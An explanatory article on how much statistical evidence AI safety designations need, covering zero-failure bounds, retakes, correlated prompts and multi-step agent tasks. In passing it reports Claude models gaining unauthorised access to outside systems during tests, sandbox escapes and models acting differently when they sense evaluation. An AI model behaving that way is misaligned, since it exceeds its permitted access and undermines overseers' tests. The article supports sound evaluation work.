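# How much evidence should be required before an AI system earns a safety designation

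## What a safety designation says and who issues one

A safety designation is a formal statement by a developer, an auditor or a regulator that a system is safe, low-risk or ready for a stated use. Aircraft and medicines have needed such statements for decades. AI systems began to receive them only in the last few years, mostly from the companies that build them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes risk ratings with its major releases. European law also provides for a conformity mark on some AI products. Few people who rely on these statements can examine the system themselves, so it matters what the issuer knew when it made them.

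An evidence gate is a rule that withholds a designation until someone has produced specified evidence, which can be of any kind. A volume gate is an evidence gate that requires a stated amount, such as a number of tests, hours of use or people exposed. For example, "no approval before 10,000 tests without a failure" is a volume gate. A rule that requires only an outside auditor's review of the system's access controls is an evidence gate but not a volume gate.

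### What the statement has to specify

Suppose a law firm gives its 500 employees an AI assistant that searches and summarises the firm's documents. Some of those documents are confidential, and only certain people may see them. If the vendor calls the assistant "safe", nobody can check the statement, because almost any outcome would be compatible with it. A version that tests could support or undermine has five parts:

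- **System:** release 3.1 of the assistant, with the firm's access controls switched on.
- **Use:** employees searching and summarising the firm's own documents.
- **Harm:** the assistant discloses a confidential record to someone without clearance.
- **Permitted harm rate:** at most 3 in every 10,000 conversations.
- **Confidence required:** 95%.

A safety designation needs to name the system it covers, because one model can reach users in several forms and the verdict can differ between them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products with the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to organisations that apply for it. A statement about how much the product would help an attacker could be true of Fable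 and false of Mythos. The verdict can also depend on when the evidence was gathered. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, based its pre-release findings about Mythos 5.2 on observations from September 23, almost seven weeks before the release, and on an early snapshot of the model.

The tests can support a designation only for the use and the harm they covered. If the firm later lets clients type into the assistant, that is a new use and needs new evidence. Tests for leaks also don't show whether the summaries are accurate.

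Issuers most easily leave the permitted rate vague, and small numbers can mislead. If each of the 500 employees holds 20 conversations a day, the firm has 10,000 a day, and a limit of 3 in 10,000 allows three leaks every working day. Few law firms would call that safe, though the same rate might be tolerable if the harm were a misspelt name.

### Four readings of 10,000 clean tests

Suppose the vendor now runs 10,000 test conversations and finds no leak. Each conversation is a trial if it is an independent opportunity for the harmful event to occur. A series of trials in which nobody observed the event is a clean record. The vendor might cite this record to support four claims, which differ greatly in strength.

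The weakest claim is that the testers saw no leak. That can be true even if a leak took place, because it may have gone unnoticed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet. A scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three of them. The fourth was in a further set of transcripts from tests with internet access, which the scan had missed, so in July it was correct to say that three incidents had been found but not that only three had occurred. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged, and found no other case as severe.

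The next claim is that the assistant passed the test suite. This adds a pass mark, which somebody chose, and a scoring method, which may be poor. The score is evidence about the danger only to the extent that the suite tracks it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, the predecessor of Mythos 5.2, describes an evaluation of whether a model can design DNA fragments that evade the screening run by gene-synthesis companies. Anthropic warned that the automatic scoring could pass designs that would not produce a working virus and could exclude some valid approaches. The company intends to drop the test.

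The law firm, however, wants to know whether leaks will be rare in use, which is a prediction about conversations that haven't happened yet. It concerns the harm rate, *p*, the probability that one trial produces the harmful event. To estimate *p* from a clean record, the vendor has to assume that the test conversations resemble the real ones and are independent of each other. Ten thousand rewordings of the same fifty questions would not qualify. If both assumptions hold, and the checks would have caught any leak, a standard formula for failure-free records gives an upper bound on *p* of about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. This just meets the limit in the example, and the test was about as large as one day of the firm's use.

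No number of passed tests can show that leaks are impossible. An assistant that leaks once in a million conversations has a 99% chance of getting through 10,000 of them without a leak. Showing that leaks are impossible requires an argument based on the system's design, for example that the assistant never receives the confidential files.

### Why 95% confidence is not a 95% chance of safety

The figure of 3 in 10,000 is an upper confidence bound that the vendor computes from the test results. The vendor's method gives a bound at or above the true harm rate in at least 95% of repeated uses. The 95% describes the method's reliability over those uses, not the probability that this particular assistant is within the limit.

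A made-up example shows why. In it, 1,000 vendors each submit one assistant, and each assistant faces 10,000 trials. In the first year, 900 of the assistants leak at a rate just above the limit of 3 in 10,000. Each of these has about a 5% chance of a clean record, so about 45 pass. The other 100 leak so rarely that practically all of them pass. Of the 145 assistants with clean records, 45, or 31%, are over the limit. In the second year, vendors have improved, and only 100 of the 1,000 assistants are over the limit. About 5 of those pass, along with the 900 good ones, so only about 0.5% of the assistants with clean records are over the limit.

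The test and the confidence level were the same in both years, and only the assistants differed. Statisticians express what they know about a system before seeing new test results as a prior, which is a probability distribution for the harm rate. Without a prior, nobody can turn a clean record into a probability that the system is safe.

Priors matter in current judgements about AI models, though they are usually not stated as numbers. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a post on how much Anthropic's assessment of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, could establish. It treated the assessment as less than critical because models of that level "seem unlikely to cause catastrophe to deploy on priors". On that view, most of the grounds for reassurance existed before the testing started. Somebody with a more pessimistic prior could accept every test result and still object to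 the release.

### The "low" rating of Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's rating of Mythos 5.2, published in November 2026, is an example of the safety designations now used for the most capable models. The company rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low. Misalignment means that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic described the harm as actions by a widely trusted system that irreversibly raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. Nobody can run trials of that event and count failures, so the evidence has to be indirect.

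*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes section by section through the new system card, the document that Anthropic publishes with each model. The evidence on alignment includes cheating on tasks during training, behaviour in pilot use, an automated audit of the model's conduct, testing by the UK's AI Security Institute, inspection of the network's internal states and tests of the model's ability to evade oversight. Another part covers attempts to escape a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain the model. Anthropic reported that the new model was less prone to escape in controlled tests, according to *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026).

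That is an improvement, but controlled tests do not measure the rate of harm in ordinary use, because the testers choose the conditions. They also do not measure the rate of the catastrophe that the rating is about. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) highlights a finding in the card that also complicates the audit. In 43% of audit transcripts, the model's internal states suggested that it thought it was being tested and that this influenced a choice it made.

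Anthropic sets out the argument connecting such findings to the word "low" at length in a separate, periodic document, and each system card then states how the new model changes the assessment. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its assessment of misalignment on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning skill at acting without detection. Others are that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, that severe and pervasive misalignment of an unknown kind is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably catch much of what remained. Four kinds of evidence support the claim about unknown misalignment: experience with earlier Anthropic models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, a review of the training that the current models actually had, and the alignment assessment, which is the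 only one of the four that consists of testing the finished model. The limitations Anthropic lists include the possibilities that models have stronger covert abilities and that they recognise tests more often than it believes.

A reader who sees only a risk rating cannot tell whether a change in it reflects a typing error or a reassessment, and Anthropic's 2026 ratings include both. *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, rated the risk from Mythos Preview "very low", though higher than for previous models. The summary of the Mythos 5 system card first gave the risk as "low", while the detailed section gave it as "very low"; Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary on June 25. In September, Anthropic did raise the rating to "low" for Mythos 5.1, citing its own increased uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents came to light. That change reflected a loss of confidence in the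 evidence as much as a discovery about the model.

Mowshowitz tentatively agreed that the misalignment risk of Mythos 5.2 is low, but wrote that ratings of this sort remain "a function of vibes", because Anthropic gathers a great deal of data, the scores rise a little, and then people decide whether the model has crossed a line. He also asked what higher number would have triggered the next threshold for biology. He disagreed more sharply about another risk, the automation of AI research. In September, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold for that risk, partly because it saw no sustained doubling of its pace of progress attributable to AI. Mowshowitz cited a later METR estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. If the two measures are comparable, a company could conclude from the best estimate that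 it is just under the threshold, but it could not be confident of that. A designation therefore has to state how much confidence it requires.

### What laws and proposals require

Neither California's law on frontier AI nor the EU AI Act sets a minimum number of tests. Both require evidence before a system is released, or something close to that, but they let the developer decide how much.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, and to summarise their assessments when they release a new frontier model. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that issues a designation without reasonable grounds takes a legal risk. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide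 to putting the law into practice, describes a bargain in which companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies get the power to check. The guide lists how detailed the frameworks must be among the choices California faces as it implements the law. SB 53 has already inspired similar legal frameworks in New York and Illinois.

The EU AI Act comes closer to creating designations in the strict sense. Providers of high-risk systems, such as AI for hiring and credit scoring, must assess their product against the Act's requirements, sign a declaration of conformity and affix the CE mark. The provider usually does the assessment itself. Article 9 requires it to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance and suited to the system's intended purpose. Such a threshold is very nearly a permitted harm rate, but the provider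 picks the value and decides how many tests are enough. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026) reported that an amendment had postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The law firm's assistant would probably fall outside the high-risk category anyway. For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act separately requires measures including state-of-the-art evaluation and documented adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Anthropic uses one compliance framework for SB 53 and for the EU's code of practice on these models.

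OpenAI has proposed an earlier gate, before a training run continues. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on September 28, 2026, borrows the idea of a safety case from aviation and nuclear power. A safety case is a structured argument that the risk of an activity is acceptable. It divides that claim into narrower ones and attaches evidence to each, so a critic can see which part would have to be wrong for the argument to fail. Anthropic's eight claims are structured in much the same way. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation would be hard.

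The requirements that Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) lists from the guidelines in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* are procedural. Someone outside the training team writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and the team has to reply. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority safety alert in time. The list includes a time limit for acknowledging alerts but no required number of tests. A dissenting report has one advantage over a required number of tests, because its author can ask whether the tests were the right ones.

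Proposals for common standards are at an even earlier stage. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published a week before the guidelines, calls for a mechanism to align national and international standards, with common measurements and incident reporting, and argues that the United States should lead. A later OpenAI proposal would require developers to show adequate safeguards at each of a series of capability thresholds before going further. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the first check would test how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI has left open where the threshold lies and what a developer would have to show to pass.

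## What a clean test record proves

A short calculation gives both the bound of 3 in 10,000 for the law firm's assistant and the number of tests a vendor needs for any other limit.

### Deriving the zero-failure bound

Suppose the assistant leaks a confidential record with probability *p* in each test conversation. Its probability of completing one conversation without a leak is 1 − *p*, so if the conversations are independent, its probability of completing *n* without a leak is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, the assistant has a 99% chance of completing one conversation without a leak, a 37% chance of completing 100, and slightly less than a 5% chance of completing 299.

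A gate with 95% confidence has to stop an assistant whose harm rate is at the limit at least 95% of the time, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ must be no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms and solving for *n* gives:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

The numerator is −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *n* is close to 3/*p*. Equivalently, *n* clean trials give an upper confidence bound of about 3/*n* on *p*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand presented it to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983), and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues presented it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). A surgeon who has done an operation 60 times without a particular complication can rule out only rates above about 5%.

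| Permitted harm rate | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

The number in the last row is about how many conversations the law firm's employees hold in 30 days. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) arrives at the same 2,995 for software that reads amounts and account identifiers from documents, and warns against treating it as a universal sample size. The number depends on the limit someone chooses.

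Raising the confidence level adds fewer tests than lowering the failure limit. Going from 95% to 99% confidence raises the requirement from 3.0/*p* to 4.6/*p*, while a limit ten times lower always takes ten times as many tests. For a limit of one in a billion, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) puts the requirement at roughly three billion clean runs of a program. The paper's solution is to analyse the code to prove that most inputs cannot cause a failure, and to sample only the rest. If the proof covers 99% of the inputs that occur in use, the number of runs falls by a factor of 100, to about 30 million. Nobody can yet do this for a large language model as a whole, but a vendor might do it for the access controls around one.

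The calculation limits only the risk of approving a bad system, and the resulting test also rejects many good ones. If the permitted harm rate is 1 in 100 and approval requires 299 clean trials, an assistant with half that rate has only a 22% chance of passing. To pass 95% of the time, it would have to be about 58 times safer than the limit. A regulator who wants to approve systems that are only a few times safer than required has to run more trials and allow some failures in them.

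### When some tests fail

The Clopper–Pearson bound extends the calculation to records that contain failures. For a clean record, the method looks for the harm rate at which zero failures would occur only 5% of the time. For a record with *k* failures, it looks for the rate at which *k* or fewer would occur only 5% of the time. With one failure, the equation is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

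The first term is the probability of no failures and the second is the probability of exactly one. Solving the equation gives about 4.7/*p* trials if one failure is allowed, compared with about 3/*p* for a clean record and 6.3/*p* if two are allowed. At a limit of 1 in 1,000, the vendor needs roughly 3,000 trials with no leak, 4,700 with one or 6,300 with two.

The margin of error taught in most introductory textbooks is calculated from the observed failure rate, so after a clean record it is wrongly zero, whether the record contains ten trials or ten million. For this reason, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) chose the Clopper–Pearson bound in *CORE-RL* when they designed acceptance tests for trained controllers that vendors supply as sealed software. They calculated that, to show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, a tester needs 45 episodes with no failures, 77 with one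 or 105 with two. With 100 failures, the tester needs 2,275 episodes, because the observed failure rate, 4.4%, is so close to 5%.

In one of their tests, a controller for a simulated four-legged robot failed in 4.64% of episodes under one combination of disturbances. The observed rate was below the 5% limit, but the upper bound was 5.14%, so the controller did not qualify under those conditions.

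### How large current test suites are

False certification means granting the designation to a system whose true harm rate is above the permitted limit. If the designation requires a clean record, the probability of false certification is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the system's true harm rate and *n* is the number of test prompts. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applied this formula to eight widely used evaluation suites of 250 to 2,100 prompts. The table gives the results for five of them, with missing values calculated using the same formula.

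| Suite | Prompts | Upper bound after a clean run | Chance of a clean run if the true harm rate is 1 in 100 | … 1 in 1,000 | … 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 1.19% | 8.1% | 77.9% | 97.5% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 0.95% | 4.3% | 73.1% | 96.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 0.75% | 1.8% | 67.0% | 96.1% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.57% | 0.5% | 59.4% | 94.9% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 0.14% | under 0.1% | 12.2% | 81.1% |

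Seven of the eight suites are long enough to keep the chance of false certification below 5% for a model with a harm rate of 1 in 100, but none is long enough for a rate of 1 in 1,000. A model with the lower rate would get a clean result more often than not on AdvBench, a well-known set of 520 harmful requests.

These figures reflect the length of the suites, not their quality. Kaur assumed the harm rates, and not all of the suites measure harm. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless requests that check whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The formula also treats every prompt as an independent trial, but many prompts in real suites are closely related, so the suites provide even less evidence than the figures suggest.

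Kaur recommends that developers publish the upper bound on the harm rate instead of only stating that testers saw no harmful output. After 520 clean prompts, they would report a harm rate of at most 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. This would take developers almost no effort, but readers usually cannot calculate the bound themselves. In nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result reported with both an exact count of harmful outcomes and an exact number of trials.

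For the rarest harms, Kaur thinks developers should stop asking for longer test suites and say openly that clean results cannot certify the model. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would still have a 37% chance of passing 100,000 trials and being wrongly certified. Kaur assumes that 100,000 trials is the practical maximum, which may be too low for a company that can search hundreds of millions of transcripts, as Anthropic did after its cybersecurity incidents. A higher maximum would let clean results certify lower failure rates, but a harm that could kill many people may need a limit far below 1 in 100,000.

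The number of attempts in a test matters most when developers say that a model lacks a dangerous ability. One success proves that a model can do something, so evaluations establish lower bounds on capability, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) puts it. Showing that a model lacks an ability requires a threshold success rate and enough attempts. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (ICML 2026), Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use a statistical test of whether the model succeeds less often than that threshold. They applied it to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings had too few trials to show that success rates were below the thresholds their policy claims implied. If a policy depends on a model succeeding in fewer than 1% of attempts, for example, 50 failed attempts are not enough,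 because a model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 61% chance of failing all 50.

A separate verdict would help when a test is too small to show whether a system has an ability. *RUBRICWORLD* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses one when deciding whether to accept changes to the instructions that an AI grader uses to mark student essays. It marks a change "unsupported" if the sample is too small for even perfect results to pass, and rejects a change only if it had a fair chance and failed. Both verdicts leave the old instructions in place. A safety designation could make the same distinction, so that nobody mistakes a lack of evidence for an ability for evidence that the system lacks it.

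### Why comparing two models takes more tests

Developers often want to say that a new model is safer than the last one. This is harder to show than a harm rate below a set limit. Kaur calculated that 299 clean prompts are enough to certify that a model's harm rate is below 1%, while detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,679 prompts for each model.

The difference comes from chance variation in both counts. With 520 prompts each, the old model should produce about 5 harmful outputs and the new one between 2 and 3. Counts of rare events vary by roughly their square root, so the expected gap of 2.6 is smaller than the combined variation of about 2.8. With 3,679 prompts each, the expected counts are 37 and 18, and the gap is about two and a half times the variation. A standard significance test would then detect the improvement 80% of the time, compared with 23% for AdvBench's 520 prompts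 and 59% for SafetyBench's 2,100 questions.

Kaur's two numbers somewhat exaggerate the contrast. The 299 tests suffice only if none fails, and a model with a true failure rate of 0.5% will usually fail at least one. To give that model about an 80% chance of certification at 1 in 100, a regulator would need to run roughly 2,000 tests and allow up to 12 failures. That is still far fewer than the 7,358 prompts the comparison takes in total.

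### Retakes

All of these figures assume that the system takes the test once. Suppose a gate requires 20 clean trials and an assistant has a harm rate of 3%. It passes with probability 0.97²⁰, which is 54%. If the vendor may try three times, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.46³, or about 90%. This gate was already weak, since 20 clean trials support only an upper bound of 14% on the harm rate, but retakes also weaken stronger gates. A system that has a 5% chance of passing once has a 14% chance of passing at least once in three attempts.

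The usual remedy is to divide the permitted error among the attempts. If a regulator allows three attempts and wants at most a 5% chance of false certification overall, each attempt may carry a 1.67% chance. That raises the requirement from 3.0/*p* to 4.1/*p* clean trials per attempt, or from 99 to 135 at a 3% limit. A regulator who doesn't want to fix the number of attempts can allow 2.5% for the first and halve the allowance for each later one. The total never exceeds 5%, and each further attempt requires about 0.7/*p* more clean trials than the one before.

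Vendors usually change the system between attempts, which may remove the problem or only teach the system the answers. Pu and colleagues therefore require unused essays for every round of their gate. They note that their guarantee covers one proposed change, and that covering many rounds would require dividing the error further. If the official test uses new questions, private testing does not raise the chance that a given bad system passes, however often the vendor does it. But if the vendor chooses which of its own runs to submit, each unreported run counts as a retake.

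### Stopping when the results look good

A tester can also weaken a gate by deciding when to stop based on the results. In the crudest version, the vendor keeps testing until it has 299 clean trials in a row and reports only those. An assistant that leaks once in 100 conversations will eventually reach such a streak, after about 1,900 trials on average.

The problem is subtler when the tester reports every failure but extends the test after seeing one. GS and colleagues suggest that testers could save effort by adding episodes only while certification still looks feasible. But their sample sizes are valid only if the number of episodes is fixed in advance. Suppose a tester plans 45 episodes but will continue to 77 if one fails, as their figures seem to permit. A controller that fails exactly 5% of the time then has a 14.5% chance of passing, above the stated error of 10%. A second extension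 would raise that chance further.

*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in ordinary AI benchmarks, where researchers call it peeking. It proposes group sequential testing, long used in medical trials. The tester decides beforehand how many times to look at the data and applies a stricter standard at each look, which keeps the total error at the intended level. On a leaderboard of 206 models that handle images and text, this cut costs by 80% for users who would accept a margin of 2.5 percentage points. The same principle applies to safety tests, but the 80% saving does not carry over, because a margin that wide is useless for a harm limit of 0.1% and the version tested relies on an approximation that breaks down for rare events.

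The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945, suits rare failures better. The tester chooses an unacceptable harm rate, say 1%, and a clearly acceptable one, say 0.1%. A running score starts at 1 and tracks how many times more probable the results so far would be at the unacceptable rate than at the acceptable one. Each clean trial multiplies the score by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991, and each failure multiplies it by 0.01/0.001, or 10. If the tester accepts a 5% chance of wrongly certifying a system and a 5% chance of wrongly refusing one, testing stops when the score falls to 1/19, and the system is certified, or when it rises to 19, and the system is refused.

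In this example, a system with no failures earns its certificate after 326 trials. One failure adds about 255 trials, and two failures within roughly the first 185 trials lead to a refusal. A fixed-length test with the same error rates would need 628 trials and allow two failures. For a system at the acceptable failure rate, the sequential test takes a little over 400 trials on average, about a third fewer. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report average savings of up to 40% when the dangerous ability is absent.

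Wald's sequential test saves trials compared with a fixed-length test that tolerates some failures. No stopping rule can certify that a system fails less than 1% of the time on fewer than 299 clean trials and keep the risk of error to 5%, because a system that fails 1% of the time has a more than 5% chance of passing that many in a row. Unlike Wald's test, some methods give bounds that remain valid whenever the tester stops. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* uses one of these methods and finds that it increases the number of runs only by a small factor.

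Bayesian statisticians object to any penalty for peeking at results before a test ends. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) appeals to the principle that conclusions should depend only on the prior and the data, whatever rule ended the data collection. That principle is sound when a regulator wants the probability that a particular system is safe, which requires a prior. To estimate how often bad systems will pass, however, the regulator has to account for the stopping rule. Under either approach, a vendor can't throw away the failures before a clean streak, because both require all the data.

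### Testing many harm categories at once

Suppose a developer tests a model for 20 kinds of harm, running 2,995 trials for each, and the model's true failure rate is exactly at the limit of 1 in 1,000 for every kind. The chance of a clean record is 5% in each category, but the chance of at least one clean record among the 20 is 64%. If the developer may issue a separate designation for each category, it will probably be able to issue at least one.

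The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of categories, so with 20 categories each gets 0.25% instead of 5%. The requirement only doubles, from 2,995 to 5,989 clean trials, even though the developer is making 20 claims instead of one. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also adapt a less strict method from R. J. Simes, which ranks the results from strongest to weakest and relaxes the standard further down the list. Neither correction helps if the developer can drop a category after seeing the results, so Pu and colleagues fix the list of requirements before anyone looks at the outcomes.

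A single designation that requires a clean record in every category does not need the correction for multiple tests. The designation is wrongly awarded only if a category that is over the limit passes, and such a category passes at most 5% of the time, however many other categories there are. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* accordingly calls for a correction only where several bounds must hold at the same time.

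Adding up separate bounds overstates the total risk. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule of three because its pessimism compounds when people combine risks. If 20 categories have clean records and a 95% bound of 0.1% each, the 95% bound on their total harm rate is also about 0.1%, not the 2% obtained by adding the bounds. If the total rate were 2%, 20 clean records would be almost impossible.

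Requiring a clean record in every category can also fail good systems. A model whose failure rate is a tenth of the limit in every category has a 74% chance of a clean record in any one of them, but only about a 1 in 400 chance of clean records in all 20. Its developer would almost certainly ask for a retake. A regulator who tests many categories can avoid this by allowing a few failures in each and requiring more trials, with both numbers fixed in advance.

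## Which tests count, and for how much

In the formula for a clean record, *n* is the number of independent trials run under the conditions that the claim covers. A vendor usually knows only the number of prompts, which can be much larger. The prompts may repeat one another, a prompt may be the wrong unit to count, and the test may differ from real use. A model that recognises the test may also behave better than it otherwise would.

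### Prompts that repeat one another

Test writers often make many prompts from one template by changing names or wording. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, so the tester learns less from the twenty-fifth version than from the first.

Statisticians measure this overlap with a correlation, *r*, which is 0 if results within a family of prompts are independent and 1 if they are always the same. For a rare harm, *r* is roughly the chance that a second prompt in the family fails once one has failed. If the harm rate is 1 in 1,000 and *r* is 0.1, a failure on one prompt raises the chance of failure on each related prompt from 0.1% to about 10%.

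With *m* prompts in each family, the standard correction is:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent trials that would carry as much information. The largest suite Kaur examined had 2,100 prompts. If a suite of that size consisted of 84 families of 25 prompts, with a correlation of 0.1 within families, the design effect would be 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, and the effective sample size would be about 618. The table shows how much the effective sample size depends on the correlation.

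| Correlation within families | Design effect | Effective sample size | Approximate upper bound after a clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2,100 | 0.14% |
| 0.01 | 1.24 | 1,694 | 0.18% |
| 0.1 | 3.4 | 618 | 0.48% |
| 0.5 | 13 | 162 | 1.8% |
| 1 | 25 | 84 | 3.5% |

Kaur warns against treating the effective sample size as an exact number of trials, because the correction describes how much an average varies, not how often a clean record occurs. A beta-binomial model, which gives each family its own harm rate, handles clean records properly. For a correlation of 0.1, it gives a bound of about 0.29%, lower than the table's 0.48% but still twice the figure for independent prompts.

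A clean record contains no information about *r*, because without failures nobody can see whether failures cluster. The vendor has to estimate *r* from something else, such as the failures of an earlier version or graded scores for each response instead of pass/fail results.

Rewording old prompts soon adds little evidence. The law firm's vendor could have produced its 10,000 test conversations by rewording 50 questions 200 times each. With a correlation of 0.1, they would count as about 480 trials, and the upper bound would rise from 3 in 10,000 to about 63 in 10,000. Even a million rewordings of those 50 questions would count as fewer than 500 trials.

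### Prompts, responses and people who ask again

Kaur gives an example from the model card for Claude 2, which Anthropic released in 2023. Anthropic tested the model on 328 prompts and reported that in four cases it gave a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. If one bad response was enough to flag a prompt, there were between 4 and 20 bad responses, or 0.24% to 1.2% of all responses.

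Users receive responses, so a claim about use needs the rate per response, which readers can't calculate from the card. Anthropic reported that one of the flagged prompts led to problematic responses in about half of its samples. This suggests that responses to the same prompt are strongly correlated, at least for that prompt.

Even the rate per response is not enough if people can ask again. Suppose model A has a 1% chance of giving a harmful response to any prompt, while model B always gives a harmful response to 1% of prompts and never to the rest. Both have a harm rate of 1% per response. Somebody who picks a prompt at random and sends it 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful response from model A, but only a 1% chance from model B. However, anyone who learns one of model B's bad prompts can use it every time.

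Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, tested how four models, all now old, respond when given the same prompt many times. The roughly 225 prompts came from AIR-BENCH, a safety benchmark, with five for each category of risk. Broadwater first took three responses to each prompt at temperature zero, the setting that makes a model's output least random. For 81.7% of prompt-model pairs, none of the three responses failed. Broadwater then took 100 responses to each prompt at that setting, and 50 or 20 at higher temperatures. Many prompts that had looked safe now produced occasional failures, and most estimates of the failure rate settled only after about 20 to 50 responses. Some models with similar scores on the three-response test had failure rates that differed by up to a factor of two.

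A prompt that fails 5% of the time has an 86% chance of producing no failures in three samples, and an 8% chance of producing none in 50.

Broadwater's conclusion that shallow testing systematically underestimates risk is right about how many prompts can fail, but it does not follow for the average failure rate. If the samples are independent, one response to each prompt gives the same average, in expectation, as 100 responses to each. To estimate the average rate from 1,000 responses, a tester should use 1,000 different prompts. If responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, ten prompts sampled 100 times each would count as only about 20 independent trials. Repeated sampling is worthwhile when the danger comes from people or programs that retry, as attackers do and as many AI agents do after an error.

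Attackers also learn from each refusal. Kaur argues that an expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the response to the last, has run one trial, not 100. A second trial means starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over. By that count, a red-team exercise in which five experts send a total of 4,000 prompts contains five trials. If all five experts fail, the 95% upper bound on the chance that the next such campaign succeeds is 45%. A developer who entered 4,000 in the formula would report less than 0.1%, but that figure would be for a single prompt rather than a campaign. The five campaigns may still be good evidence, but to judge how good, the developer needs to know how often similar campaigns succeed against a model known to be unsafe.

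### Tasks in which progress carries over

Some harms take several steps. For example, an AI agent that spreads without permission might have to set up a server and then get the money to keep it running. Agents rarely complete such a task in a test, so evaluators divide it into milestones, start the agent from a prepared state before each one, and record whether it reaches that milestone. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues used this method on two of Google's models, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra. On one task with four steps, each model tried every step ten times without help and failed all 40 attempts.

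*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many attempts such a record can cover if the agent's chance of completing the task has to stay below 1%, with 97.5% confidence. An attempt is one try at one step. The record covers 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps the steps it has already passed.

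Both calculations start from an 8.8% chance of success at each step. An agent with that chance would fail 40 times in a row 2.5% of the time, so 40 straight failures are not enough to rule it out at this level of confidence.

An agent that loses all its progress after a failure has to succeed four times in a row. The chance of this from any one starting point is 0.0881⁴, or about 1 in 16,600. In a series of 169 attempts, a run of four can start at 166 points, and adding up their chances gives just under 1%. This slightly overstates the risk, because an agent that has just passed a step is continuing a run and can't start a new one. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used a computer-assisted proof to raise the number of attempts that keeps the risk below 1% to 185.

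An agent that keeps its progress needs four successes anywhere in the series. Ten attempts contain 210 different sets of four, so the chance of at least four successes is 0.8%. An eleventh attempt raises it to 1.2%.

The difference grows with the number of attempts. While the risk is small, doubling the attempts doubles it for an agent that starts over and multiplies it by roughly 16 for an agent that keeps its progress. Suppose a developer wants to show that an agent making a million attempts has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing a four-step task. The developer needs about 1,200 failed tries if each failure erases the agent's progress, and about 16 million if the agent keeps its progress.

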